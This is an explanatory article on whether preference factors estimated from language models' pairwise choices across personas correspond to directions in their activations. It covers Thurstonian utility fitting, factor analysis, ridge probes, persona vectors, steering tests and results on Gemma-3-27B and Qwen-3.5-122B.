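# Do the preference factors measured in language models' choices match directions in their activations?

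## Measuring preferences from choices and from activations

Measuring a language model's preferences means estimating which tasks, outcomes or answers it favours, and how strongly. A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment, and developers usually train it further to answer as a helpful assistant. A model prefers one option to another if it picks that option more often when given the same two many times. This use of "prefers" implies nothing about whether the model has feelings.

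Researchers study language models' preferences because of concerns about AI safety and AI welfare. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) argues that the risk from AI systems depends increasingly on their goals and values as well as their abilities. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann et al., 2026) points to theories of consciousness in which a system must internally represent how good or bad things are before anything can feel good or bad to it.

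Researchers can measure a language model's preferences from its choices or from its activations, the numbers the network computes while producing an answer. The first method needs only the model's answers, so it also works on closed commercial systems. Reading activations requires access to the network itself, so anyone but the developer needs an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public.

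### Choices and fitted utilities

Much of the later work measures choices with the procedure of Mazeika and colleagues. They wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each prompt presents two of them as options A and B, and the model must reply with only the letter of the one it would prefer. This is a forced choice, and repeating it over many pairs is called pairwise choice. In most of the experiments, they ran each prompt ten times, at a setting that lets the answer vary between runs, and presented each pair in both orders.

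Swapping the order of the options corrects for a model's tendency to favour one letter. On pairs with no clear favourite, GPT-4o often leaned towards A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly towards B, whichever outcome was listed there. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a learned way of expressing indifference when the format forbids a tie. In support, they show that averaging the two orders, which turns "always A" into an even split, gives a utility model that predicts unseen choices better. A position bias that appears only when the options are close would produce the same improvement, so the result does not settle the interpretation. The distinction hardly matters for the measurement, since averaging cancels the effect either way.

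To turn answers into numbers they use a Thurstonian model, after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. Each option x has a utility that fluctuates from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and on each occasion the option with the higher draw wins. The fitted utility of x is the estimate of μ(x). Gilg and colleagues find their estimates by maximum likelihood, which means searching for the values under which the observed answers are most probable, and so maximising

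log L = Σ [ n(x,y) · log Φ(z) + n(y,x) · log Φ(−z) ], where z = (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))

The sum runs over the pairs the researchers asked about, and n(x,y) counts how often the model chose x over y. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and Φ(z) is the predicted probability that x wins. If the denominator is 1, the option with higher utility is predicted to win 58 per cent of the time when the utilities differ by 0.2, and 97 per cent when they differ by 1.9.

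The formula depends only on z, so the utility scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every mean leaves z unchanged, and so does doubling every mean and standard deviation. A utility of 0.6 therefore means nothing by itself, and it can't be compared directly with a utility of 1.0 from another fit. For this reason, Gilg and colleagues standardise the utilities within each persona before comparing personas.

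The number of questions is the practical constraint, since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs. Mazeika and colleagues fit the utility model to a random set of pairs, then add pairs whose fitted utilities are close and whose options have had few comparisons, refitting as they go. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) uses a smaller set of 144 scenarios and compares all 10,296 pairs, with ten answers each. The adaptive method seems to lose little by skipping pairs. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report from Gilg and colleagues' project, used only about 15 comparisons per task on Google's open-weight model Gemma-3-27B, and three repeat runs gave utilities that correlated at 0.94 with the first.

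Mazeika and colleagues ask which state of the world a model would prefer, so they mostly collect stated preferences. Gilg and colleagues instead have the model pick one of two tasks and carry it out, which makes the choice closer to the model's ordinary behavior.

Researchers test such a fit on pairwise choices held out from the fitting. Across 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models, Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted utilities predicted these choices better in larger models, and that circular preferences (x over y, y over z, z over x) fell below 1 per cent in the largest. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) requires this accuracy to be at least 0.85 before using the utilities, and all 28 of its fits passed. High accuracy means that one ranking summarises the choices well, but it doesn't show whether anything in the network corresponds to that ranking.

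### Contexts, factors and loadings

A fitted utility describes a model's preferences in the context where they were measured. That context is everything around the question, including the persona the model plays, the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), the language and the wording. Mazeika and colleagues repeated their measurement on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in seven languages, with typing errors, with reworded questions and with the questions placed in the middle of long software logs, and the utilities stayed strongly correlated. Changing the persona can have a larger effect. When they had a model answer as various American politicians, the utilities of the Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez personas correlated at 0.98, while those of the Sanders and Donald Trump personas correlated at 0.13.

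Measuring the same options in several contexts gives a table, like the invented one below for one model, four tasks and four contexts. Each context has its own fit, with zero at the column's average and the unit chosen so that the denominator in the formula is 1.

| Option | No persona | Teacher | Prankster | Evil | Mean | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain fractions to a child | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
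| Write a birthday poem | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Convert a date to another format | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Write a threatening letter | −1.3 | −2.1 | 0.3 | 1.1 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| **Factor score** | 0.96 | 1.92 | −0.96 | −1.92 | | |

Three of the rows move together. Going from the teacher to the evil persona, the fractions and the poem lose value while the threatening letter gains it. Factor analysis, which psychologists developed for test scores and questionnaires, explains such joint movement by an unobserved variable, here a preference factor. It writes each entry as

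utility(option, context) = mean(option) + loading(option) × factor(context) + remainder

An option's loading is how strongly it responds to the factor. The factor score is the factor's estimated value for one model in one context. A common way to calculate it is to multiply each option's departure from its mean by its loading and add up the products. For the evil persona, that gives 0.4 × (−0.8) + 0.4 × (−0.8) + 0 × 0 + (−0.8) × 1.6 = −1.92. The remainder is zero in this table because the numbers are made up. Real tables are much messier and usually need several factors.

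The label "harmless against harmful" is a person's interpretation of the factor's loadings, not a result of the calculation. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) points out that the factor's sign is also a convention, because reversing all loadings and all scores together fits the data equally well.

The date task has the same utility in every context, so its loading is zero and it adds nothing to any score. But if the model has a preference core, a part of its preferences that stays the same across contexts, it would appear in this task's row. A factor estimated from differences between contexts describes only what changes, and the constant part goes into the column of means, which the analysis subtracts at the start.

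The arbitrary scale also makes it hard to compare personas. The teacher persona scores twice as high as the model without a persona. Standardising each column, as Gilg and colleagues do, makes the two nearly identical: 0.79, 0.53, 0.40 and −1.71 without a persona, and 0.81, 0.65, 0.24 and −1.69 for the teacher. We cannot tell from the choices alone whether the teacher persona has stronger preferences or gives the same ranking with less noise.

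Gilg and colleagues built such a table for Gemma-3-27B, with 500 tasks and 16 contexts (fifteen personas and none). They applied principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis that finds the weighted sums with the largest variance, and the first two components accounted for 52 per cent of the variance. Other studies use different models in place of contexts. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models 300 questionnaire items about their own habits, thirty times each, and extracted five factors such as guardedness and verbosity. The two halves of the runs produced nearly identical loadings, but the factor scores correlated at only 0.09, on average, with how people rated the same models' answers. The models were describing themselves, so the gap may not carry over to choices between tasks,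 but it shows that a factor can replicate almost perfectly and still predict little.

A dominant factor can also reflect something other than what the questions are meant to measure. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, and one component accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variance in scores. It appeared across tests of empathy, mindfulness and personality, and the evidence tied it partly to how readily a model claims inner experience and partly to how socially desirable an answer is.

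Choosing how many factors to keep also takes judgement. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* applied a standard criterion to simulated survey answers and found four to seven factors, depending on which model had answered. Contreras found that the same criterion extracted too many factors, and chose five after comparing solutions with five to nine. Questioning a model repeatedly does not help much because, as Contreras notes, thirty runs of one model are not thirty independent cases. Thirty runs in one context are not independent either.

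### Activations, directions and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token, every layer adds its result to a running vector called the residual stream. An activation is the value of that vector at a given layer and token. Gemma-3-27B has 62 layers and vectors of 5,376 numbers, so a 100-token prompt produces 6,200 activations.

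A direction is a vector of the same length as an activation that researchers take to represent a property, such as a trait, a value or how much the model favours an option. The projection of an activation onto a direction is a single number, calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), for example, averages the activations at layer 20 over the tokens of a response and uses the projection of that average onto a trait vector as a score for the trait. Researchers choose the layer and the tokens, and a different choice can give a different score.

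One way to obtain a direction is to train a probe, a linear model that predicts some measured quantity from activations. Gilg and colleagues predict the fitted utility of a task as

μ̂ = w · x + b

where x is the activation at the token that closes the user's turn, recorded while the model reads the task alone, with no rival task in view. They fitted w and b on 4,000 tasks. With 5,376 weights and only 4,000 examples, an unrestricted fit could reproduce any set of utilities, so they used ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and set the strength of the penalty on 1,000 further tasks. The weights w are the direction. In the invented table, a probe for the model without a persona would have to produce 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and −1.3 from the activations for the four tasks.

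The other method doesn't require utilities. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) uses one system prompt that brings out a trait ("Respond like a strategic planner.") and another that suppresses it ("Do not plan or outline.") to generate two sets of responses. It then subtracts the mean activation over the second set from the mean over the first to get a difference-in-means vector. Researchers call this a persona vector if the property is a character trait, and a value vector if it is a value such as benevolence or power.

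Ridge regression and the difference in means are closely related mathematically but can give different directions even on the same data. For a quantity with only two values, such as "trait present" and "trait absent", the ridge solution is the difference in means multiplied by the inverse of a matrix that records how the activation's coordinates vary together. A very strong penalty makes that matrix irrelevant, so the two directions coincide. With a weaker penalty, the probe puts less weight on coordinates that vary a lot for unrelated reasons, which changes its direction.

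They also tend to order different parts of the table. A probe for fitted utilities orders the options within a column, so it is most naturally compared with the fitted utilities. A persona vector for evil orders the columns, since the mean activation under the evil persona should lie further along it than the mean under the teacher persona. It is therefore most naturally compared with the factor scores.

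A high projection shows only that the property and the direction go together. To find out whether the direction affects what the model does, researchers steer: while the model runs, they add a multiple of the direction to the activation,

h' = h + c·v

where h is the original activation, v the direction and c the strength, positive to push towards the property and negative to push away from it. Gilg and colleagues express c as a fraction of the average length of the activations at that layer, so that 0.06 means a push of 6 per cent. In pairwise choices they add the direction on the tokens of one task and subtract it on the tokens of the other, and they compare the effect with that of a random direction at the same strength. *Persona Vectors in Games* steers at layer 20 and records what the model then does in economic games, for instance how much money it shares.

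Steering grew out of methods that derive a vector from contrasting prompts and leave the model's weights unchanged. *VSPO* (2026), which reviews this history, warns that the effect can depend heavily on how researchers build the vector, on the layer and on the steering strength, and that one vector may carry several attributes. Researchers can treat a steered model as one more context by giving it all the pairwise choices again, fitting a new column of utilities and computing that column's factor score with the original loadings.

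Choices and activations give two estimates of what a model prefers, but these may not measure the same thing. A utility scale can summarise thousands of choices even if no single direction captures the computations behind them. A direction can predict the utilities merely because it tracks the topic of a task and the model chooses some topics more often than others. It is also possible that the network computes something like how much an option is favoured in the current context, that the direction tracks this quantity, and that the choices depend on it. In that case, the utilities and the direction's predictions should still agree when the context changes, and steering along the direction should change the utilities.

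## What would count as a match between a factor and a direction

A factor's loadings and a direction have no coordinates in common, so there is no angle between them to measure. In Gemma-3-27B, a factor estimated from choices among 500 tasks has 500 loadings, one per task, while a direction has 5,376 entries, one per coordinate of the activation. A comparison has to use something that can be obtained from both, such as a score for each context or the change in choices when researchers steer the model.

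Four tests do this. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. Prediction: the projection onto the direction predicts the factor score in contexts that played no part in finding the direction.
2. Arrangement: given several factors and several directions, related factors have similar directions and opposed factors have opposed ones.
3. Score shift: steering along the direction changes the factor score.
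4. Item pattern: steering changes the utility of each option in proportion to its loading, and changes little else.

The prediction test is the easiest to pass by accident. An activation has far more coordinates than Gilg and colleagues had contexts, so some direction will almost always reproduce all 16 factor scores exactly. Passing the test is evidence of a match only if the direction also predicts the scores in new contexts.

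Measurement error can make a good match look poor. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, gives the standard rule that a measure's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability, which is roughly how well it agrees with itself when repeated. With a reliability of 0.40, the ceiling is about 0.63, so a projection that correlates at 0.5 with such a factor score has reached about four fifths of the maximum. High reliability does not guarantee that a measure is valid, because a bias the model learned from its training text will reappear in every repetition.

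### Why the angle between two probes misleads

The arrangement test needs a measure of how similar two directions are, usually the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. Comparing whole sets is safer than comparing single pairs, because an analyst can rotate a set of factors without changing how well it fits, so a single factor may have no unique axis.

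For probes, the cosine can give the wrong answer. Take an activation with only two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, each with variance 1, and suppose that they correlate at 0.9. One probe has the weights (1, 0) and so outputs x₁. The other has the weights (0, 1) and outputs x₂. The cosine between them is 0, as if they measured unrelated things, but their outputs (or readouts) correlate at 0.9. For probes with weights w₁ and w₂, the correlation between the readouts is

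w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, with the variance of each coordinate on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. The numerator is the covariance of the two readouts, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations. In the example this is 0.9 / √(1 · 1). If all coordinates had the same variance and none correlated, Σ would cancel and the formula would reduce to the ordinary cosine.

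Two probes can also have a high cosine but negatively correlated readouts. Suppose x₁ has variance 0.01, x₂ has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated. Probes with weights (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) have a cosine of 0.92, but their readouts correlate at −0.6, because their weights on x₂ have opposite signs and x₂ accounts for most of the variance in both readouts.

Real activations have this kind of lopsided variance. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.3-70B's activations varied mostly along fewer than 100 dimensions out of 8,192. They trained probes on these activations to separate true from false statements of several kinds and tested each probe on the other kinds. The formula above, with Σ taken from the test data, predicted how well a probe would transfer with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. In *Comparing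 Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) extended the comparison to 24 datasets and three models. The formula's R² was always at least 0.93, while the cosine's was as low as 0.06.

Both results concern probes trained to tell two classes apart. R² fell to 0.79 when Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte used difference-in-means directions as the reference. Persona vectors and value vectors are of this type. For them, the formula still gives the correlation between two projections, but it is a less reliable guide to whether one direction could replace the other as a detector. The match also depends on the choice of Σ, because activations under an evil persona may vary differently from activations with no persona. Two probes can therefore agree in one context and disagree in another.

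Comparing a probe with a difference-in-means vector by cosine is even harder, because the two can point in different directions for the same signal. Suppose that x₁ contains a signal plus noise, and x₂ contains only the same noise. The best probe is (1, −1), which subtracts the noise and leaves the signal. The difference in means is (1, 0), because only x₁ changes when the signal rises. The cosine between these vectors is 0.71. In practice the gap can be much larger. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), researchers trained 150 probes to separate two classes of activation and compared each probe's weights with the activation pattern, the direction along which the activations change as the readout changes. The median cosine was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The pattern was nearly identical to the difference in means, with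 a cosine of 0.99.

A few coordinates with very large values can also dominate a raw cosine. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), the raw cosine between a direction in a base model and its counterpart in one distilled successor ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on the data split. The cosine between probes for two personas is therefore weak evidence about whether the personas share a representation.

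Two directions with correlated readouts can still have different effects when used for steering. In the example with x₁ and x₂, adding (1, 0) raises x₁ without changing x₂, a combination that rarely occurs naturally. If the later layers use only x₂, this addition does nothing, even though a probe on x₁ predicts the model's behaviour well.

### Why a moved score does not prove a moved factor

The score-shift test sounds like direct evidence, but a factor score is a weighted sum, and many different changes in the options produce the same sum. With the item's mean moved to the left-hand side, the factor equation given earlier becomes

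yᵢ = λᵢη + eᵢ

where yᵢ is item i's departure from its mean, λᵢ its loading, η the factor and eᵢ the remainder. If the remainders all have the same variance (the "unique variance"), the natural estimate of η is the value that minimises Σ(yᵢ − λᵢη)². Setting the derivative to zero gives Σλᵢ(yᵢ − λᵢη) = 0, and so η = λ·y / λ·λ. This is the sum of products from the invented table, divided by λ·λ, which is 0.96 in that table and turns its scores into 1, 2, −1 and −2. If steering changes the items by Δy, the score changes by

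Δη = λ·Δy / λ·λ

Suppose four items have loadings 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Then λ·λ = 0.64 + 0.49 + 0.36 + 0.25 = 1.74. The table shows two steering results.

| Loading | Push on all items | Push on one item | Change the factor predicts | Residual, push on all | Residual, push on one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.175 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.375 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
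| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

Steering that moves all four items in line with their loadings gives λ·Δy = 1.74, so Δη = 1. Steering that moves only one item gives 0.8 × 2.175 = 1.74, so Δη is again 1, and the two cases can't be told apart from the score alone. The residuals differ. They are zero in the first case, while in the second their squares add up to 1.89 + 0.49 + 0.36 + 0.25 = 2.99, or 63 per cent of the total squared change.

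This is true of any factor score. The residual is always perpendicular to the loadings, so it adds nothing to the score however large it is. With four items there are three independent ways to change the answers without changing the score, and with 500 options there are 499. Unequal unique variances can make the problem worse, because the best estimate then weights each item by λᵢ divided by its unique variance. If each item has a total variance of 1, the first item's unique variance is 0.36 and it gets the most weight. Raising that item alone by about 1.64 would then raise the score by 1.

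In the invented table, raising the factor by one unit turns the column without a persona into the teacher's column. Explaining fractions and writing the poem gain 0.4 each, the threatening letter loses 0.8, and the date task doesn't change. Lowering only the threatening letter's utility by 1.2 raises the score as much as raising the factor does, but the utility of explaining fractions doesn't rise. Pairwise choices reveal only differences between utilities, so the check has to use gaps between options. The gap between the fractions task and the date task widens from 0.3 to 0.7 if the factor moved, and stays at 0.3 if only the letter's utility changed.

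Steering can also change the score by making the answers more random. Doubling the noise in the model's choices halves every fitted utility. In the invented table, this would cut the score without a persona from 1 to 0.25 but leave the ranking of the options unchanged. Standardising the utilities removes this effect, as it did for the teacher persona.

The item-pattern test has a basis in statistics. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation*, distinguish a factor model that only describes how items vary together from a structural one, in which outside influences reach the items only through the factor. They prove that in a structural model any outside variable must affect the items in proportion to their loadings, so a treatment's effect on item i divided by λᵢ must be the same for every item. Here the treatment is steering, and because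 researchers set its strength themselves, nothing else about the context can explain the change. In the example, the four ratios are all 1 after the push on every item, and 2.72, 0, 0 and 0 after the push on one.

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's worked example is the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a widely used questionnaire of five statements that fits a single factor well. In data on about 12,000 Americans, higher agreement with four of the statements was associated with a lower risk of dying in the next four years (risk ratios between 0.72 and 0.85). Agreement with the fifth, about changing almost nothing if one could live one's life again, was associated with almost no difference in risk (0.98). The test statistic was 57.25, but it would average about 4 if the factor were structural. So a scale can have excellent internal statistics and still not measure one thing that acts on the world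 as a unit. They point out that this doesn't make it a bad scale, and that rejecting a single factor doesn't identify the right structure. Passing the test doesn't prove that a factor is structural, but a factor that passes with many different treatments becomes more credible.

They also give a version that does not depend on estimated loadings but requires a treatment with at least three levels, such as negative, zero and positive steering. It checks whether the pattern of changes across items stays the same at every level and varies only in size. This test is weaker, because a direction that moves only one item, in proportion to the steering strength, would also pass. To show that the factor moved, researchers also need to compare the pattern with the loadings.

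### Shared content and shared mechanism

A match could arise because contexts share content, meaning that the model ranks the options the same way in each of them. It could also arise because they share a mechanism, meaning that a single direction tracks how much the model currently favours an option, whichever option that is. Only one of these explanations supports the idea of a preference core, and the tests so far do not distinguish between them.

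Two personas can share preferences without sharing a direction in the model's activations, and the reverse is also possible. A model could rank tasks identically as a teacher and as a mathematician but compute the ranking along a separate direction for each. Somebody studying only its choices would find a core of shared preferences, but a probe carried over from one persona to the other would fail. Another model could reverse its ranking when it takes on an evil persona but represent both rankings along the same direction, so that the threatening letter scores low on it in one context and high in the other. Its choices would show no core, but the probe would work on both personas.

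Separating them requires contexts in which the rankings differ. Gilg and colleagues compared two correlations in Gemma-3-27B. The evil persona's utilities correlate at −0.15 with those of the model without a persona. If the probe trained without a persona had learned only what the default assistant likes, its predictions for the evil persona should also correlate slightly negatively with that persona's utilities. Instead they correlated at +0.24. The prediction is weak, but its sign is the opposite of what shared content would give. This supports some shared mechanism but gives no evidence for a stable core, since the preferences themselves had reversed.

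A preference direction can reproduce a factor score, although it orders the options within a context and so is not the score's natural counterpart. In the invented table, a perfect preference direction would produce −0.6, −0.8, 0.3 and 1.1 for the four tasks under the evil persona. Subtracting the row means from these values and applying the loadings would give the correct factor score. The preference direction would therefore pass the prediction test for every factor in the table, even though it is not the direction for any of them.

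Steering would distinguish a direction for the factor from a pure preference direction. Adding a pure preference direction to the tokens of every option raises the model's preference for all of them equally, so its choices don't change. Adding it to one option and subtracting it from the other does change choices, but the researchers pick which option gains. Adding a direction for the factor at every token should raise the model's preference for harmless tasks and lower it for harmful ones, without anyone labeling the tasks.

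### Readable, causal, both or neither

A direction is readable if it can predict a preference or a factor score, and causal if steering along it can change the model's choices. It can be only readable, only causal, both, or neither, and each of these four results has an obvious interpretation and at least one alternative.

If a direction is readable and causal, the simplest account is that the model uses it when choosing. But when a steering vector works, other vectors would have worked too. Steering changes the model's output by approximately J·v, where v is the vector added and J is a matrix describing how the output responds to small changes in the activation. Many vectors v₀ satisfy J·v₀ = 0, so under this approximation, adding any of them to v leaves the output unchanged. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove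 this for small steering vectors and test it on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits, including formality and truthfulness. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector made an average difference of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, below 0.2, the usual cutoff for a negligible effect.

They also compared vectors found by two separate methods. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet the effects on the text differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. Two vectors that point in such different directions may have similar effects because neither has much effect, and only a comparison with the unsteered model could rule that out. Mathematically, and regardless of this experiment, a change in the score shows that some component of the vector matters but doesn't identify which one.

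"Causal" can also mean that the model needs the direction to make its choices, which is a stronger claim than that adding the direction changes them. Gilg and colleagues removed their preference direction from Gemma's activations at every token, and 98 to 99 per cent of the model's choices stayed the same at every layer they tried. When they removed random directions, 75 to 96 per cent stayed the same. They suggest that the choice depends on many directions, enough of which remain after the removal. They also trained a new probe after removing the first direction, and then another, and these predicted utilities for similar tasks almost as well as the original. Only the original direction predicted utilities well on topics absent from its training. So a direction can predict preferences and change them when added, and still be one of several that carry the information.

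A direction that is readable but has no causal effect may be a by-product. The network computes the quantity, or something correlated with it, but the choice depends on something else. Gilg and colleagues found a case of this kind in Qwen-3.5-122B. The probe predicted utilities with a correlation of 0.946, compared with 0.874 in Gemma at the layer where they steered it. Steering towards a task rather than away from it changed the probability of choosing it by 0.06 in Qwen and by 0.94 in Gemma. Steering Qwen up to forty times harder did not help. This was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, and steering at a single layer may not suit Qwen-3.5-122B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only some of its parts.

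Truth probes show the same pattern within a single model. Ying and colleagues found directions that identified truth in every domain, but steering Llama-3.3-70B along the general direction made it slightly worse at favouring correct answers, while steering along directions specific to one domain made it better. If preferences work the same way, the direction that predicts best across contexts could be a poor one to steer along, and researchers who tested only that direction would wrongly conclude that the model's preferences have no causal direction.

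Steering may also fail because of the vector itself. A probe's weights include terms that only cancel noise, and adding them to the activations disturbs coordinates unrelated to the preference. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) attributes unreliable steering with difference-in-means vectors mainly to training pairs whose activation differences point in inconsistent directions, so that their average represents none of them well. When the individual differences agreed with the average, steering had larger effects and moved fewer examples the wrong way. Researchers can measure this agreement before steering, and if it is low, a failure to steer is weak evidence about the model.

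Conversely, a direction that changes the score without predicting it most often suggests a generic disturbance. Steering along it might suppress refusals, favour one answer letter or degrade the text, and any of these can change a weighted sum of choices. The obvious controls are to steer along a random direction at the same strength and to check the pattern of effects across items. The direction may also fail to predict the score for less worrying reasons. The contexts in the study may barely differ on the factor, the factor scores may be too noisy, or the researchers may be reading at the wrong layer. Gilg and colleagues' steering worked best at layer 23 of Gemma and had little effect beyond layer 26, while their probe predicted utilities best at layer 32. A test that used one layer for both steering and prediction could find that a direction changes the score without predicting it, or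 the reverse, purely because of that choice.

A direction that is neither readable nor causal would be the clearest mismatch, but also the hardest result to interpret. A different direction might match the factor, perhaps at layers or tokens nobody examined. The model could also represent the factor in a form that no single direction captures, such as several features that have to combine. Or the factor may be an artefact of the measurement, in which case there is nothing for a direction to match.

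### When the factor model fits badly

This last possibility is serious because factor models developed for people often describe language models' answers poorly. Researchers usually check the fit with confirmatory factor analysis. They decide in advance which questions belong to which factor, set all other loadings to zero, and test whether the correlations implied by this structure match the observed ones. A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), which is near 1 for a good model. Psychologists typically want at least 0.90 or 0.95.

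Early results were discouraging. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a standard questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits. The simplest factor model, with one factor per trait, fitted GPT-4's answers about as well as people's, but it fitted none of the data well. Dividing each trait into three narrower ones brought the fit close to acceptable for the human data but worsened it for almost all of the language model data. In *Limited Ability of LLMs to Simulate Human Psychological Behaviours* (2024), simulated answers to questionnaires on aggression, creative self-confidence and mood also did not have the expected structure.

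The problem remains in more recent models. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* tested the five-factor and four-factor structures used for a questionnaire about how students regulate their own learning. On answers from Gemini, GPT, Llama, Mistral and Claude models, the CFI was between 0.71 and 0.83 for both structures. Having the same number of factors is not enough for a match if the questions group differently. In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024), answers to a 60-item personality test suggested seven factors both for people and for GPT-4. The human factors mostly grouped the questions as theory predicts, but GPT-4's made no recognisable sense.

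Ordinary reliability statistics do not reveal this. Contreras describes an earlier study of three models in which answers to questions about the same trait seemed consistent, as they should in a good test, even though the factor structure was far from acceptable. The models tended to agree with whatever statement they were given, including both of two opposites, and the distortion reached 1.5 points on the answer scale. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) extends this criticism to model personality profiles in general, and separates the trait from the model's way of responding and from the questionnaire's design.

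A response habit of this sort is enough to create a factor. If models differ in how readily they agree, and agreement always counts towards the trait, then all the answers rise and fall together and the analysis returns a strong factor with positive loadings everywhere. There could easily be a direction for agreeing, too. It would predict the factor score, and steering along it would move the items in proportion to their loadings. All four tests could succeed and the match would be real, but it would be between a direction for agreeing and a factor labelled "extraversion". Showing that a factor measures a preference requires separate evidence, such as whether the score predicts which tasks the model will choose to do.

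Pairwise choice avoids this problem because a model cannot agree with both options, but it introduces a smaller one. Fitted utilities have no natural zero, so researchers usually set their average in each context to 0. One option's utility can then rise only if others fall. With four options of equal variance, the correlations between their utilities must average −1/3, whatever the model prefers, so a single factor with large positive loadings on all four cannot fit the data. With 500 options, the correlations must average only −0.002, which is one reason to prefer large sets.

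A poor fit to a human structure doesn't rule out a good fit to another, such as the single dominant component that Plisiecki and colleagues found. Lin describes instruments designed for language models that do better, including one that infers values from freely written text instead of ratings and largely reproduced the circle of Schwartz values. On this view, some of the failures are due to a bad method, not a lack of anything to measure. Factors estimated from the model's own choices are probably more promising for finding a matching direction than factors taken from human questionnaires, although they are harder to name and rest on fewer independent cases.

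Lin also cites a stricter criterion from measurement theory: a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists in the system and changes in it cause changes in the score. Researchers can rarely test this causation in people, because they cannot change a person's extraversion and leave everything else alone. With an open-weight model they can at least try, by steering. But steering changes the score whether or not the attribute exists, so the item-by-item changes matter more than the score.

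## Probes that predict a model's choices from its activations

A direction passes the prediction test if it predicts factor scores in new contexts. Most researchers have run a simpler version, in which a probe predicts the fitted utility of each option in a single context, usually the model with no persona.

Mazeika and colleagues built such probes in early 2025 for open-weight models of several sizes. They ran 500 outcomes through the network one at a time and trained a probe on the activations to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility, using the probe weights that best fit the model's choices. The probes predicted held-out choices more accurately in larger models and at deeper layers. In the largest models, they were nearly as accurate as utilities fitted separately for each outcome. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent values exist inside the network as well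 as in its answers.

The accuracy alone doesn't establish that, because a probe can predict many choices just by detecting a text's subject, and larger models tend to represent the subject better too. Mazeika and colleagues reported no comparison with a probe given only the subject matter.

### The preference probe in Gemma and Qwen

Gilg and colleagues made that comparison, using tasks that the model chose and then carried out. They drew 6,000 tasks from five public collections: WildChat (real conversations with ChatGPT), Alpaca (short everyday instructions), MATH (competition problems), BailBench (harmful and other requests that tend to provoke refusals) and STRESS-TEST (requests that set values against each other). They randomized the order of the tasks in each pair to cancel any position bias. They then fitted one utility per task and trained ridge probes on activations from Gemma-3-27B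 and Alibaba's larger Qwen-3.5-122B. The Gemma probe used the activation at the end-of-turn token, which closes the user's message. The Qwen probe used the activation at the last token before the reply, which worked slightly better for that model.

They then compared the probes' predictions with utilities from an independent round of choices, on tasks the probes had not been trained on. (The paper gives the number of test tasks as 1,000 in one place and 4,000 in another.) The correlation was 0.867 in Gemma and 0.943 in Qwen, so the predictions accounted for about 75 and 89 per cent of the variance. Noise in the utilities explains little of Gemma's shortfall from a perfect correlation. The project's earlier report, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, found a correlation of 0.94 between repeat runs, and with that much noise a perfect probe would still reach about 0.97.

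A language model also sorted the tasks into 14 topics, such as mathematics, coding and fiction. When Gilg and colleagues trained the probe on 13 topics and tested it on the remaining one, for each topic in turn, the correlation was 0.834 in Gemma and 0.872 in Qwen. The drop is small, so the probe had learned more than which topics the model likes. However, the test is easier than it sounds because harmful requests, security and legal questions, and attempts to manipulate the model count as separate topics, so a probe that never trained on one of them had still trained on closely related topics. The correlation also pools the predictions for all topics, so a probe can score well by predicting each topic's average correctly, even if it ranks the tasks within a topic poorly.

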